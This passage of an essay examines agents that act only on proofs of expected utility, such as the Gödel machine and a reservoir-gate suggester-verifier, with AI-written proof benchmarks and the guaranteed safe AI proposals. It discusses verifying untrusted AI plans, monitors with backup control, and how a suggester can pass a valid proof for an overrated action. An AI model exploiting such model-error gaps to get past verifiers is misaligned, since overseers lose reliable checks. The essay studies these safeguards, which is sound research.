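where d_p and c_p don't depend on x. Hutter's example is the multiplication of two n-by-n matrices. Starting from the school method, which takes about 2n³ steps, HSEARCH would discover by itself a method that takes on the order of n^2.81 steps, and for large enough matrices it would be only about five times slower than that method. The difficulty is c_p, which contains the cost of finding the proof by brute force. With a proof of just 1,000 bits, c_p is about 10³⁰⁹ steps, so "large enough" means larger than any matrix anyone could store.

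AIXI(t,l) applies the same idea to an agent. Before its first action, it goes through every possible proof of up to L bits. It keeps each program, of at most l bits and at most t steps per decision, that provably never overestimates its own expected reward. It needs no further proofs after that. For each decision, it runs all the programs it kept, which may number 2^l, and takes the action of the one with the highest estimate. Schmidhuber gives the set-up time as on the order of L · 2^L. Hutter's own theorem, in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives L² · 2^L, because checking each of the 2^L strings takes about L² steps. The discrepancy hardly matters, since at L = 1,000 the two figures are about 10³⁰⁴ and 10³⁰⁷ steps.

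### What an intelligent suggester saves

These methods require so much computation because they treat all programs of the same length as equally promising. A searcher with some knowledge of the subject can give likelier programs a higher probability. If it gives the right technique a probability of one in a thousand, the factor 1/P(w) is 1,000, however long the technique is. For example, a mathematician who wants to prove that a loop always finishes looks for a quantity that shrinks on every pass, rather than trying random strings of symbols.

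A suggester is free to use any such knowledge, because the agent's guarantee doesn't depend on how it found the proof.

The search for an action may even supply most of the proof. If the suggester finds the best gate schedule by ruling out the alternatives one at a time, with a reason for each, a record of its work is nearly a proof. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, measured how long it takes to produce such proofs with clingo, a program that finds solutions to a list of rules, such as the cheapest set of measures that blocks every attack on a network. AI agents modified clingo to print a proof of each answer, and printing the proofs takes about 1.16 times the solving time. A suggester that gets its ideas from a neural network has no such record and must construct a proof separately.

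Finding a proof still takes some trial and error. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, a system that uses an ordinary commercial language model, Anthropic's Fable-5, to write proofs for the proof checker Lean. An agent splits the goal into parts and passes them to other agents, which can split them again. The hardest proofs took more than 300 agents. In one example, the system produced about 30,000 tokens (pieces of words) of trial and error to find a single proof step of 30 tokens. That is an overhead of a factor of 1,000, compared with 10³⁰ for the blind search.

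The suggester can also save effort by proving less. Schmidhuber imagines an agent with an empty fridge at 8 pm, half an hour before the shops close. It has no time to work out the best route to the supermarket, but it can quickly prove that leaving now is better than staying at home, and it can settle the route on the way. It also doesn't need to know how good either option is. For instance, to justify doubling a routine's speed, it may be enough to show that making the change takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime.

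### Proofs that are long however one searches

A perfect suggester would find the shortest proof at once, but it would still have to write that proof out, and the verifier would have to read it. Some short true statements have only extremely long proofs. Gödel showed in 1936 that the length of a proof can depend on the choice of axioms.

Let S be the sentence "S has no proof in T of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols". If S had such a proof, T could prove that the proof exists, which would refute S, so T would contradict itself. So if T is consistent, S is true. T can also prove S, by checking that no string of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols is a proof of S. But because S is true, every proof of S in T has at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. If we add the axiom that T is consistent, the argument that S is true becomes a proof about a page long. Gödel's speed-up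 theorem generalises this. For any saving, however large, some theorem of T has a proof in the stronger theory that is shorter by at least that much.

Suppose a ticket pays 1 if S is true, and the fallback action is worth 0.5. If T is consistent, buying the ticket is provably good, unlike betting on T's consistency. But no agent that reasons in T could ever complete the proof. An agent with the extra axiom could write one in about a page.

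S is artificial, but long proofs also turn up in practical questions. Suppose 200 valves upstream of the reservoir can each be open or closed, which gives about 10⁶⁰ combinations, and the suggester needs to prove that no combination floods the town. A single bad combination would disprove the claim, but a proof has to rule out all 10⁶⁰. Sometimes one fact rules them all out together, such as a spillway that can carry the flow from all 200 valves at once. The question is whether true claims of this kind always have a reasonably short proof.

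NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly, as "some combination causes a flood" does. coNP contains the same problems with "yes" and "no" exchanged, so "no combination causes a flood" belongs there. If every true claim that no combination causes a flood had a quickly checkable proof whose length grew only as a fixed power of the number of valves, NP and coNP would be the same class. Most researchers believe they differ, in which case some of these claims have no short proof in any system with a fast checker. Nobody has proved that they differ, and a proof would also show that P is not equal to NP, which is another open question.

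Target theorems can contain claims of this kind. Suppose each combination of valves is equally likely, and utility is 1 if the town stays dry and 0 if it floods. Then EU is 1 if no combination floods the town, and at most 1 − 2⁻²⁰⁰ if any does. If the fallback's value is between 1 − 2⁻²⁰⁰ and 1, the target theorem is equivalent to the claim that no combination causes a flood. If the fallback's value is well below 1, a few thousand random trials would convince most people that the target theorem is true, but would not prove it.

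Philipp's experiments show how large such proofs get in practice. A tiny example has four conditions: "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y", and "not x or not y". No choice of true and false for x and y meets all four, because the first two together force x to be true, the third then forces y to be true, and the fourth fails. In the proof format Philipp used, each line names the earlier lines it uses, so the checker never has to search. His checker, running on a laptop, accepted 206 proofs totaling 21 gigabytes. The longest is 4.6 gigabytes, about the size of several thousand books. So a proof can be far too long for a person to read and still be practical for a suggester-verifier agent. Proofs may become impractical for families of problems where the length doubles with every extra valve.

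### What proofs have cost in practice

The best-known early measurement comes from seL4, the core of an operating system. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that seL4's code does what its specification requires. The code was about 8,700 lines and the proof about 200,000, or about 23 lines of proof for every line of code. The proof took about 20 person-years, including about nine for tools and libraries that others could reuse. Designing and writing the program had taken about 2.2 person-years.

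AI has since greatly changed how much effort it takes to find proofs. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications and asked language models to write programs in three languages, with proofs that the programs meet the specifications. In Dafny and Verus, the model adds hints to its program and an automatic solver fills in the details of the proof. In Lean, the model has to direct the proof itself. Each model usually had five tries and could learn from the checker's error messages. The main results were as follows.

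| Language | Tasks tried | Solved by the best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% | 26.8% |

These figures date from September 2025, and results in Lean have improved much since then. Bursuc and colleagues' models together solved 25.4% of the Lean tasks from VERINA and 8.1% of those from CLEVER, two smaller collections that the benchmark drew on. In October 2026, Ganguly and colleagues reported that EasyProver had settled all 189 VERINA tasks and 113 of the 143 CLEVER tasks that worked with their version of Lean. The comparison is inexact because EasyProver was given fixed statements to prove and also got credit for refuting false ones. EasyProver also settled 597 of the 600 proof tasks in NTP4VC, which come from industrial software, while the best specialised prover in an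 earlier study had managed 3%.

More rounds of correction also help. *AxDafny* (2026) describes an agent that writes Dafny programs and revises them after each failed check. The models it tested gained between 25% and 33% over 15 rounds.

Since EasyProver had solved nearly all the problems in the existing tests, Ganguly and colleagues built a harder one. They had an AI write solutions to programming puzzles in the language Rust, translated these into Lean automatically, and generated statements about the translated programs. These programs contain details that textbook versions leave out, such as numbers that overflow when they get too large. EasyProver had 30 minutes for each of 2,000 statements and proved 1,054 of them, or 52.7%. Some of the others may be false and therefore unprovable.

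A typical proof in this test had 104 lines and the longest had 1,167. The six programs the researchers examined closely had 5 to 22 lines of proof per line of Rust, so some had nearly the same ratio as seL4. AI has evidently reduced the cost of writing each line of proof much more than it has reduced the number of lines.

Cryptography offers a direct comparison with human labour. *ShannonProver* (Ma, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) automated the proofs that an encryption scheme is secure as long as its building blocks are. A human expert specifies the scheme and states the theorem. One AI agent breaks the theorem into smaller lemmas, other agents try to prove them, and the first agent revises the plan when they fail. For ChaCha20-Poly1305, a scheme that protects much internet traffic, the system finished the proof in five hours for about $420, reworking about a fifth of its lemmas. Ma and colleagues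 estimate that the original proof took experts a few person-months, though no record of the effort survives. Another scheme, MEE-CBC, took the system two hours, compared with a few person-weeks for the experts.

The cost varied a great deal from lemma to lemma. When the system started from the experts' own list of lemmas, the whole proof cost $233.65. The 27 most routine lemmas cost $40.98, and most of the rest went to lemmas that required a new idea or a careful comparison of two programs. The search method also mattered for hard lemmas. On a sample that included these harder types, the system proved 67% of the lemmas with a single line of attack and 90% when it could start a fresh attempt from an earlier point.

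Philipp's project went further by having AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, do all the writing. They produced three fast checkers for solver proofs, with 87,245 lines of Rust code and 44,653 lines of supporting theory and proof in the proof assistant Isabelle. No human reviewed the code or proofs. A human and further AI agents did review the specifications, which took substantial work. One specification went through six independent reviews before it was ready, and four of them found serious errors, although the agents' own tests had passed every time.

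Philipp's figures also show that checking can take significant time. The tool Verus normally accepts a solver's answer that a program is correct without checking it. Independently certifying all 3,726 of the solver's answers took about 22 minutes, compared with about 23 minutes for the original verification. An agent with a tight deadline has to allow for this extra time.

### From theorems about code to theorems about actions

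These results carry over best to proposals that are themselves programs, such as a new gate controller or a change to the agent's own code. The vericoding tests resemble the suggester's situation in that the model could change its program to make the proof easier. A suggester has even more freedom, since it can also drop a proposal and look for another. In the harder test, by contrast, EasyProver had to prove the statement it received.

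In other respects, target theorems are likely to be harder. Somebody first has to write down EU and the world model formally. This only has to be done once, but even for small programs, formal specifications are flawed fairly often. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of solved tasks, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the original. Separately, any errors in the world model carry over to proofs about EU.

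Target theorems also make broad claims, because a proof that one action is at least as good as another has to cover everything that affects utility. EasyProver proved 84.1% of statements about special cases, such as what a program does with an empty list, but only 31.0% of those that set out in full what a program must do. It needed 336 lines for one proof about a 67-line program that sorts numbers in even positions upwards and numbers in odd positions downwards. The proof shows only that the program finishes without an error and returns a list of the right length, not that the output is sorted.

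Long arguments are also harder to prove than their separate steps. In *ProofGap*, Xie, Hui and colleagues (2026) cut textbook solutions in calculus and related subjects into 26,116 small steps, and tested models on both steps and whole exercises. With eight short attempts at each problem, the two best models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-sol, both proved 87.9% of a sample of 280 steps, but only 13.9% and 21.4%, respectively, of the exercises those steps came from. The models had to find the intermediate steps of an exercise themselves, while each separate step came with all the earlier results. Much of this gap is due to the limit of eight short attempts. EasyProver, which could use far more computation on each problem, proved 669 of 672 problems from the Putnam, a notoriously difficult mathematics competition for students.

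There is also a selection effect, because experts had already proved the security of ChaCha20-Poly1305 and textbook exercises have solutions. The target theorem for a newly suggested gate schedule may have no short proof, or may be false.

An agent that makes many similar decisions can prove a general result once and reuse it. During a dry month, the suggester could spend weeks proving that any schedule with certain properties is better than keeping the gate shut whenever the river is above a certain level. On a stormy night it would then only have to show that its new schedule has these properties, which might take seconds. A general proof can therefore be worth the time for an agent that faces a new input every evening, although Schmidhuber criticises HSEARCH for proving that a program works on all inputs when only one is of interest.

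### A worked example with 99 units

The burden of a proof requirement also depends on what the agent chooses to prove. Suppose the suggester has 99 units of computing time. Finding a candidate action and its value takes 1 unit, and attempting a proof takes 10, whether or not it succeeds. This is close to the ratio for seL4, where the proof took about nine times as much work as the program. The values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the best of n candidates has an expected value of n/(n + 1).

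Without a proof requirement, the agent looks at 99 candidates, and the best has an expected value of 0.99. If it proves every candidate, each one takes 11 units, so it gets through only 9 and the expected value falls to 0.90. But it only needs a proof for the action it will take. If it looks at 89 candidates first and then uses the last 10 units proving the best one, the expected value is 89/90, or about 0.989. The proof requirement then lowers the expected value by only about 0.001.

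This assumes that the winner has a proof. Suppose only half the candidates have one, at random, and the suggester can't tell which without trying. It works down from the best candidate and needs two attempts on average, which use 20 units and leave 79 for the search. The k-th best of 79 candidates has an expected value of 1 − k/80, and k averages 2, so the agent expects about 0.975.

That figure is for an agent that can run over its budget when it is unlucky and save time when it is lucky. With a strict limit, looking at 79 candidates would leave time for two attempts, and both would fail a quarter of the time. If the fallback is worth 0.40, the best fixed plan is to look at 49 candidates and keep 50 units for up to five attempts. All five fail one time in 32, and the expected value is about 0.946.

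The loss can be much larger if the best candidates are the hardest to prove. Suppose a proof for a candidate of value v takes 10/(1 − v) units, which is 20 units at v = 0.5 and 100 at v = 0.9, and the suggester can use this formula to plan its search. It has to divide its budget between finding better candidates and proving a good one. With n candidates, it has enough left to prove a value of up to v = 1 − 10/(99 − n), and the best candidate below that limit is worth about 1/(n + 1) less than the limit. The expected value is highest, at about 0.827, with 23 candidates, which leaves 76 units for the proof.

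A harsher possibility is that no candidate above 0.8 has a proof. A suggester that has this information can look at 89 candidates, ignore those above 0.8, and prove the best of the rest, for an expected value of about 0.789. Without it, the suggester wastes time on the top candidates and can look at only about 30, for an expected value of about 0.77, again with a flexible limit.

| What the agent does or faces | Candidates | Expected value |
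|---|---|---|
| No proof required | 99 | 0.99 |
| Proves every candidate | 9 | 0.90 |
| Proves only the winner | 89 | 0.989 |
| Half have proofs, flexible limit | 79 | 0.975 |
| Half have proofs, strict limit | 49 | 0.946 |
| Proofs cost 10/(1 − v) | 23 | 0.827 |
| No proofs above 0.8, and the suggester knows | 89 | 0.789 |
| No proofs above 0.8, and it doesn't know | about 30 | 0.77 |

How much a bigger budget helps depends on the case. When proof costs rise smoothly, a budget of B units gives an expected value of about 1 − 17/(B + 1), so with 999 units the agent would reach 0.983. When there are no proofs above 0.8, the agent cannot exceed 0.8 on any budget.

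With evenly spread values, there is little left to gain after the first few dozen candidates, so the example may understate the importance of search. Suppose instead that values follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, which has no upper limit, so that a few candidates are much better than the rest. The expected best is then 5.18 without proofs, 2.83 if the agent proves every candidate, and 5.07 if it proves only the winner. Proving every candidate now loses nearly half the value, but proving only the winner still loses little. This small loss depends on the suggester identifying the winner before it has a proof. If its estimates are poor, it may use its 10 units on a mediocre candidate or a false target theorem.

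It is unclear how often better candidates are harder to prove, but Ganguly and colleagues give one suggestive example. EasyProver proved that two programs based on simple, slow sorting methods always finish without an error. It failed to prove the same for a program based on merge sort, which is much faster on long lists, because that program had eight loops whose positions depended on one another. Similarly, Bursuc and colleagues found that longer programs failed more often, and EasyProver's success rate fell from 66.7% on easy puzzles to 37.6% on hard ones. But people have proved merge sort, a standard algorithm, correct many times, so EasyProver lacked the time or skill to find a proof. This looks more like the case where the effort of proving rises with value than the case where proofs stop at 0.8.

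## What can be proved about actions in an uncertain physical world?

A proof about EU applies to the real reservoir only as far as the agent's world model does.

If the probability of a storm is s, the half-open gate has an expected utility of 0.6 + 0.2s and the shut gate 0.8 − 0.8s. Opening the gate halfway is therefore at least as good as shutting it whenever the chance of a storm is 20% or more. In the agent's model, the chance is 50%, so the proof takes only a few lines. If the true chance is 10%, the proof is still valid, but the agent's expected utility is 0.1 lower than under its fallback policy.

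### Axioms about chance

Schmidhuber was often asked whether the Gödel machine's proof search makes sense in an uncertain world. He answers that it does, once the designers add the standard axioms of probability theory and define utility as an expected value. He points out that machine learning researchers regularly prove theorems about methods for dealing with random data. One of his sample theorems is, roughly, that whenever the machine is in a certain state with a certain input, there will be a moment within the next 15,597 steps at which six particular input bits have particular values with a probability above 0.998. The theorem covers every probability distribution that the axioms allow. The axioms may be strong enough to describe a completely predictable environment, or weak enough to allow any distribution that a computer could calculate.

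An axiom can state a 50% chance as easily as a certainty, but probability theory does not supply the 50%, and sensor readings only partly make up for this. The Gödel machine can turn its current input into a theorem, for instance that the signal from the river gauge read 3.2 metres at 8 pm. To prove anything about the river, it also needs an axiom that connects the signal to the water, and this axiom is false if debris has jammed the gauge. Schmidhuber adds that any physical computer can make errors, so he thinks a realistic version of the machine would have no certain theorems, only statements that are true with some probability.

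Fallenstein and Soares consider formal logic better suited to source code than to the physical environment, and they also allow a probability distribution over environments. They expect self-improving AIs to use logic mainly to gain very high confidence in some property of a future version's code. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who had described the Löbian obstacle in 2013, made a similar remark. Code suits proofs better than physical systems such as rivers do because it is already a formal text, and engineers build processors to follow it step by step.

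### Proving that a gamble is worth taking

An agent that demands proofs can still take risks. Suppose the fallback action has a certain utility of 0.5, and the suggester proposes an action that yields utility 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its expected utility is p. Nobody knows p exactly, but the designers are confident that it lies between 0.45 and 0.90.

They could require a proof that the action is at least as good as the fallback for every p in this range. There is no such proof, because the claim is false at p = 0.45. Or they could treat every value in the range as equally likely. The action's expected utility is then the midpoint, 0.675, and the proof is trivial, even though the action may fail nearly a third of the time.

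In the first case, stronger axioms or a larger proof budget would not help, since a sound T never proves a false sentence. The agent needs evidence about p. Suppose someone tries the action 110 times under similar conditions and it succeeds 77 times, a rate of 0.70. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, p is at least

0.70 − √(ln(1/δ) / (2 · 110)),

except in a fraction δ of such experiments. For δ = 1%, the bound is about 0.555. The designers can now narrow the range to between 0.55 and 0.90, and the action beats the fallback for every p that remains.

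| Assumption about p | Claim to prove | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from 0.45 to 0.90 | p ≥ 0.5 for every such p | False at 0.45, so no proof |
| All values from 0.45 to 0.90 equally likely | 0.675 ≥ 0.5 | Easy proof |
| 90% chance of 0.45, 10% chance of 0.90 | 0.495 ≥ 0.5 | False, so no proof |
| Anywhere from 0.55 to 0.90 (after the tests) | p ≥ 0.5 for every such p | Easy proof |

T can prove Hoeffding's inequality, but not that these 110 trials were outside the misleading 1%, that they were independent, or that conditions will stay the same. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million test miles safely. That record may stop being a good guide to its safety if human drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. So the new lower bound is still an assumption in the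 proof, though a much better supported one than before.

### Wide and narrow sets of models

Requiring a proof for every p seems to sacrifice a lot here. The agent loses 0.30 by refusing if p is 0.80, but would lose only 0.05 by accepting if p is 0.45. If all values are equally likely, refusing loses 0.175 on average, and accepting is a mistake only one time in nine.

However, those averages assume that all values are equally likely. The table's third row uses the same range with different weights, and the average falls below 0.5. If the designers have no evidence for one set of weights over another, the proof's conclusion is no more reliable than their guess.

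The suggester's search makes this worse. Suppose it can choose among 1,000 actions that are each actually worth 0.45, and the model's estimate of each is off by up to 0.10 in either direction, with all errors equally likely. About a quarter of the actions will appear to be worth 0.50 or more. A suggester that looks for the highest EU will submit one with an estimate of almost 0.55 and a valid proof, and the agent will do worse than its fallback policy. This can happen even if the suggester isn't hostile, because the action with the highest estimate tends to be one whose value is overestimated.

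A model can therefore be accurate on average and still be a poor basis for proofs. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) reviews 163 works on models that AI systems use for planning and control. Yu likewise concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish a model's safety, because errors at any stage, from observation to feedback, can lead to unsafe decisions.

The agent can protect itself by requiring a proof to hold for every model error of up to 0.10. It then accepts only actions that the model values at 0.60 or more, which excludes all 1,000 bad ones but also an action that the model correctly values at 0.58. Any widening of the set of models likewise excludes both bad actions and good ones. The agent accepts the most actions, including overrated ones, when it uses a single precise model, and it would accept almost none if the set contained every possible model.

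davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, proposed an early plan based on such sets (davidad is the online name of David Dalrymple, the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*). Modellers would describe the world at many levels, and the agent would treat the description as standing for a whole set of probability distributions. A commenter summarised the plan with a task from AI safety discussions, which is to put two strawberries on a plate that are identical down to their cells and to change nothing else of importance. An untrusted AI would have to prove that its method achieves this with high probability in every model in the set. The hope is that for any harmful plan, at least one model predicts the harm, so that no proof exists. But the set must not be so wide that it includes freak events, such as the random motion of molecules lining up in the worst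 possible way, because then no useful plan would pass either. The commenter thought much of the difficulty lay in finding a set between these extremes, and that it should be possible to show the idea working in a toy example first. davidad reportedly agreed.

The sets in this plan are convex, which means that any weighted average of two members is also a member. Expected utility changes linearly between distributions, so a proof that an action is at least as good as the fallback at every corner of the set also covers every point inside. In the example with one unknown probability, the proof only has to check the two ends of the range. With 30 independent unknown probabilities, each with its own range, the ends can be combined in about a billion ways, so the proof must include an argument for which combination is worst.

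### Bounds in place of exact values

A realistic EU calculation covers far more than two outcomes. If the rain in each of 24 hours can take ten levels, there are 10²⁴ possible storms, even ignoring the valves upstream and the following night. A proof therefore usually works with bounds, showing that the action is worth at least L, that the fallback is worth at most U, and that L is at least U.

Loose bounds make the agent refuse good actions. The half-open gate has a value of 0.70 and the shut gate 0.40. If the suggester can establish each value only to within 0.20, the lower bound L for the half-open gate is 0.50 and the upper bound U for the shut gate is 0.60, so the proof fails even though the half-open gate is better by 0.30. The proof succeeds if the bounds are accurate to within 0.15. Tighter bounds usually need more computation and longer proofs.

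Comparing the two actions directly sometimes solves this problem. Suppose the proposed plan works whenever an old pump works, and the probability of that is between 0.45 and 0.90. The fallback needs the same pump and also a valve that works nine times in ten. If we bound each action separately, the plan has at least a 0.45 chance of working and the fallback at most 0.81, so the bounds don't show which is better. But if the pump works with probability p, the plan works with probability p and the fallback with probability 0.9p, so the plan is better in every model.

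Other bounds avoid the sum, so their proofs don't have to go through individual sequences of events. Suppose the water is five steps below the flood level and five above its normal level. Each hour it rises by one step with probability q, which is at most 0.2, and otherwise falls by one. Give every level a danger score, with 1 for the flood level, 1/4 for the next level down, 1/16 for the one after that, and so on. The average score an hour later is the present score times 4q + (1 − q)/4, which is at most 1 when q is at most 0.2. If a score is never negative and never rises on average, its chance of reaching 1 is at most its starting value, which here is 1/1024. The chance of a flood before the water returns to normal is therefore below 0.1%.

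Mathematicians call such a score a supermartingale. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) lists supermartingales among the certificates that an AI could search for and a small trusted program could check. Neural networks can learn certificates of this general kind for systems where nobody could write one by hand.

The flood proof covers every model in which q is at most 0.2, so its bound can be much too high when q is smaller. If q is really 0.1, the chance of a flood is about 1 in 59,000, and the bound overstates it by a factor of almost 60. An agent that needed proof that the chance was below 1 in 10,000 would reject the plan based on this bound, even though the true chance is well below that.

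### Guaranteed safe AI

The most prominent attempt to apply proofs to AI systems in the physical world is a family of proposals that Dalrymple and colleagues call guaranteed safe AI. They combine a world model, a safety specification that defines mathematically what effects are acceptable, and a verifier that certifies that an AI's output meets the specification according to the model. As with a suggester, nobody has to understand the AI that produces the output. But a specification typically limits harm rather than comparing two actions as a target theorem does, so a proof that the chance of a flood is below 0.1%, for example, needs no upper bound on how well the fallback would do.

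Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A simulator that a neural network has learned and nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Cause-and-effect models that AI systems generate rank higher, and those that human experts fully audit rank above those that people only test. Models proved to correctly simplify the laws of physics rank higher still. The top level needs no model because the specification holds in every possible world. One system can mix these levels, for instance by using a rigorous model of its own engineering and a weaker one of society.

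Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's 2023 proposal in this family aims to derive the models from physics. Dalrymple and colleagues consider current physics accurate enough for this in ordinary conditions, but they expect the computations to be immense. They also concede that a perfect theory of physics would not be enough. For example, whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells that somebody has to learn from observation.

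Andrew Dickson raised several objections to these proposals. Proofs are about symbols, which only approximate physical systems. The most serious dangers from AI involve human bodies, minds and societies, and nobody can model these precisely or measure their starting state in enough detail. Even with a proof about some machine, a buyer would have trouble confirming that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Dickson also read the proposals as promising failure rates of 0%. Agustin_Martinez_Suñe replied that this is inaccurate, since the specification may itself be about the probability of harm.

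Ammann (2025) answers in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be correct without being precise. A model that predicts only that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees doesn't need an exact forecast or complete data about the starting state. Ammann calls this sound overapproximation: the model includes everything that could happen, and perhaps much that couldn't. The flood proof above is an example, provided that q really is at most 0.2.

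A model is easy to make sound by allowing for every possibility, so the practical question is whether a sound model can be narrow enough for useful actions to be approved. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* took shape, replied to Ammann that he found claims of this kind "risible". He also complained that advocates talk about simple, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but about advanced AI in general to argue that it is necessary. Other commenters, writing less than a year after the paper appeared, thought it was too early to dismiss the approach.

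One of Ammann's own examples shows that a model can be useful without being sound. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation. The contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber was the hardest part to model, and the engineers approximated it with three extra springs. The robot beats most human players, but the approximation has no certified limit on its error. It is good enough for an agent that is allowed to miss, but a proof about where the ball will land would need such a limit.

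Dalrymple and colleagues make three further arguments. One is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved to meet its specification in the model will also meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ over n steps. For ε = 0.001, this bound is about 90% after 100 steps but 37% after 1,000.

The same reasoning applies to target theorems. Let r be the chance that the model goes wrong at some point. Utility lies between 0 and 1, so each action's value can be off by up to r, and a proved advantage survives in reality if it is at least 2r. With ε = 0.001, the half-open gate's advantage of 0.30 survives for 162 steps, while an advantage of 0.01 survives for only five. More calculation can confirm a small advantage in a computable EU, but it cannot reduce the model's error, so small advantages may be impossible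 to confirm in the physical world. The value of ε is also an estimate that no theorem guarantees.

They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably, and so to be a serious danger, must live in a world predictable enough to model. This is plausible, but the AI's predictions may come from a neural network that no one can translate into axioms. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a model of human behaviour may have to give up either accuracy or clarity. A suggester-verifier agent could lose a lot as a result. Suppose the suggester has learned to recognise from satellite pictures that a storm will miss the valley. If the world model has no terms for what the suggester has detected, the agent will refuse a plan that relies on it. The difference in EU between the best good action and the best one proved doesn't include this loss, because EU doesn't take into account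 what the suggester has learned.

Finally, they argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the model down, but it doesn't show that agents should refuse every action that can't be justified using the model.

Ammann also suggests ways to limit the damage from a bad model. A monitor can compare what happens with what the model predicted, and hand control to a backup system when they diverge. In another design, an advanced controller has to prove only that the backup could still bring the system to safety after the next couple of steps. The model then has to predict fewer steps, which reduces n in (1 − ε)ⁿ. Hatfield-Dodds approves of monitors but says they would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That doesn't seem to follow, since the guarantee depends on the model, which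 the monitor tests. But a monitor helps only if the first sign of trouble comes before the damage.

### What the research had produced by 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple led at first and Ammann now directs. It originally aimed to show AI running physical systems, such as energy grids, with mathematical safety guarantees, but has since moved towards software. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that the programme would stop selecting a team to build specialised AI, because ordinary AI models were likely to gain the necessary skills anyway. Instead, the agency would build a broader set of tools for proofs and models. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and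 air traffic control.

ARIA later cancelled a planned second round of funding for applications to physical systems and made cybersecurity the priority. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the rapid progress of AI as the reason, and Dalrymple had added that results come faster in information technology. So the change is not evidence that proofs about physical systems failed, but it postponed what would have been the most informative test of them.

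The first-round projects on physical systems continued. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of how those chains operate, and began working with companies on applications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theoretical projects, many of them on how to represent different kinds of uncertainty in one formal language. This work lays foundations for guarantees about deliveries or power supplies, but such guarantees would still need models that have held up when tested against real data.

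Ammann's 2026 thesis takes its precedent from HACMS, an earlier programme in which the US defence research agency DARPA installed formally verified software, including the seL4 operating-system core, on real vehicles. The software withstood sustained attacks by expert hackers, even on a helicopter with a crew. This shows that proofs about code can hold up in a physical machine under skilled attack. However, the proofs covered only the software, not whether the helicopter could fly safely through a storm. The thesis leaves open how quickly the methods can spread from cybersecurity to other kinds of engineering.

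Some researchers hope to have AI learn models suited to proofs from the start. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that build a predictive model and a simpler symbolic version of it together, and keep measuring how far the two differ. It cites earlier work in which agents learned models with a measurable error of this kind. A proof could use the measured error as the margin it has to allow for. But the agent would have measured that error only in situations it has already met, and a suggester that proposes something new could take it outside them.

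### Where the models are good

Proofs about actions are most useful where people have made the environment predictable. Chip designers follow rules that keep transistors behaving like the switches in the formal model. Designers of communication protocols decide which messages count as valid. Engineers have written models by hand for aircraft controllers, whose operating conditions they know well or can restrict.

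Good theory helps even where nobody controls the environment. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that a better understanding of engineering later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. Bridge builders never had an exact model of wind or traffic, so they used cautious estimates and built bridges stronger than an average day requires.

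Ammann considers the approach well suited to electrical grids and supply chains, where the science is solid and chaos does not dominate. It can also work for large numbers of people, since a city's demand for electricity on a winter evening is fairly predictable, though one household's is not. Ammann does not recommend it for problems that depend on what particular individuals do, or for chatbots, since no one can write a formal definition of a safe conversation.

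Medicine and biology are harder. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that predicting whether a DNA sequence is harmful would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and that the function of about 40% of human RNA is unknown. Ammann replies that a virus could be shown to be harmless without simulating a whole body, by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and proving that no pair lets the virus in. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. Ammann accepts that the full scheme is beyond current capabilities, and even the narrower test needs a reliable model of how proteins interact.

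Omohundro, commenting on Ammann's reply, avoids the biology. A safety board would list permitted DNA sequences, and the proof would only have to show that a synthesis machine cannot make anything else. The machine and its software are much easier to model than biology. But the machine would also be unable to make any harmless sequence that the board had not yet approved.

In the reservoir example, the gate's software and the volume of water behind it are easy to model, the weather is harder, and the people downstream are hardest. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest representing people by a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for each one. Suppose the suggester proposes sounding a siren and then releasing water across the flood plain. If the set includes ignoring the siren, the agent will reject the plan, even if everyone would have left. A suggester that takes this into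 account can look for a plan whose value doesn't depend on the siren, such as releasing the water slowly from the afternoon on. If such a plan exists and is nearly as good, the agent loses little by having a poor model of human behaviour, but it will keep the gate shut if every good plan depends on people leaving.

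## Which improvements to itself can the agent approve?

Changes to the agent's own code may be the most valuable things its suggester can propose, because a better control program helps every night, whereas a better gate schedule helps on only one stormy night. A program that gains 0.05 a night gains more in two weeks than the best possible plan gains in a single evening.

Some of these changes are no harder to approve than any other action. Others require the agent to rely on proofs that its successor hasn't found yet, and those changes run into the Löbian obstacle.

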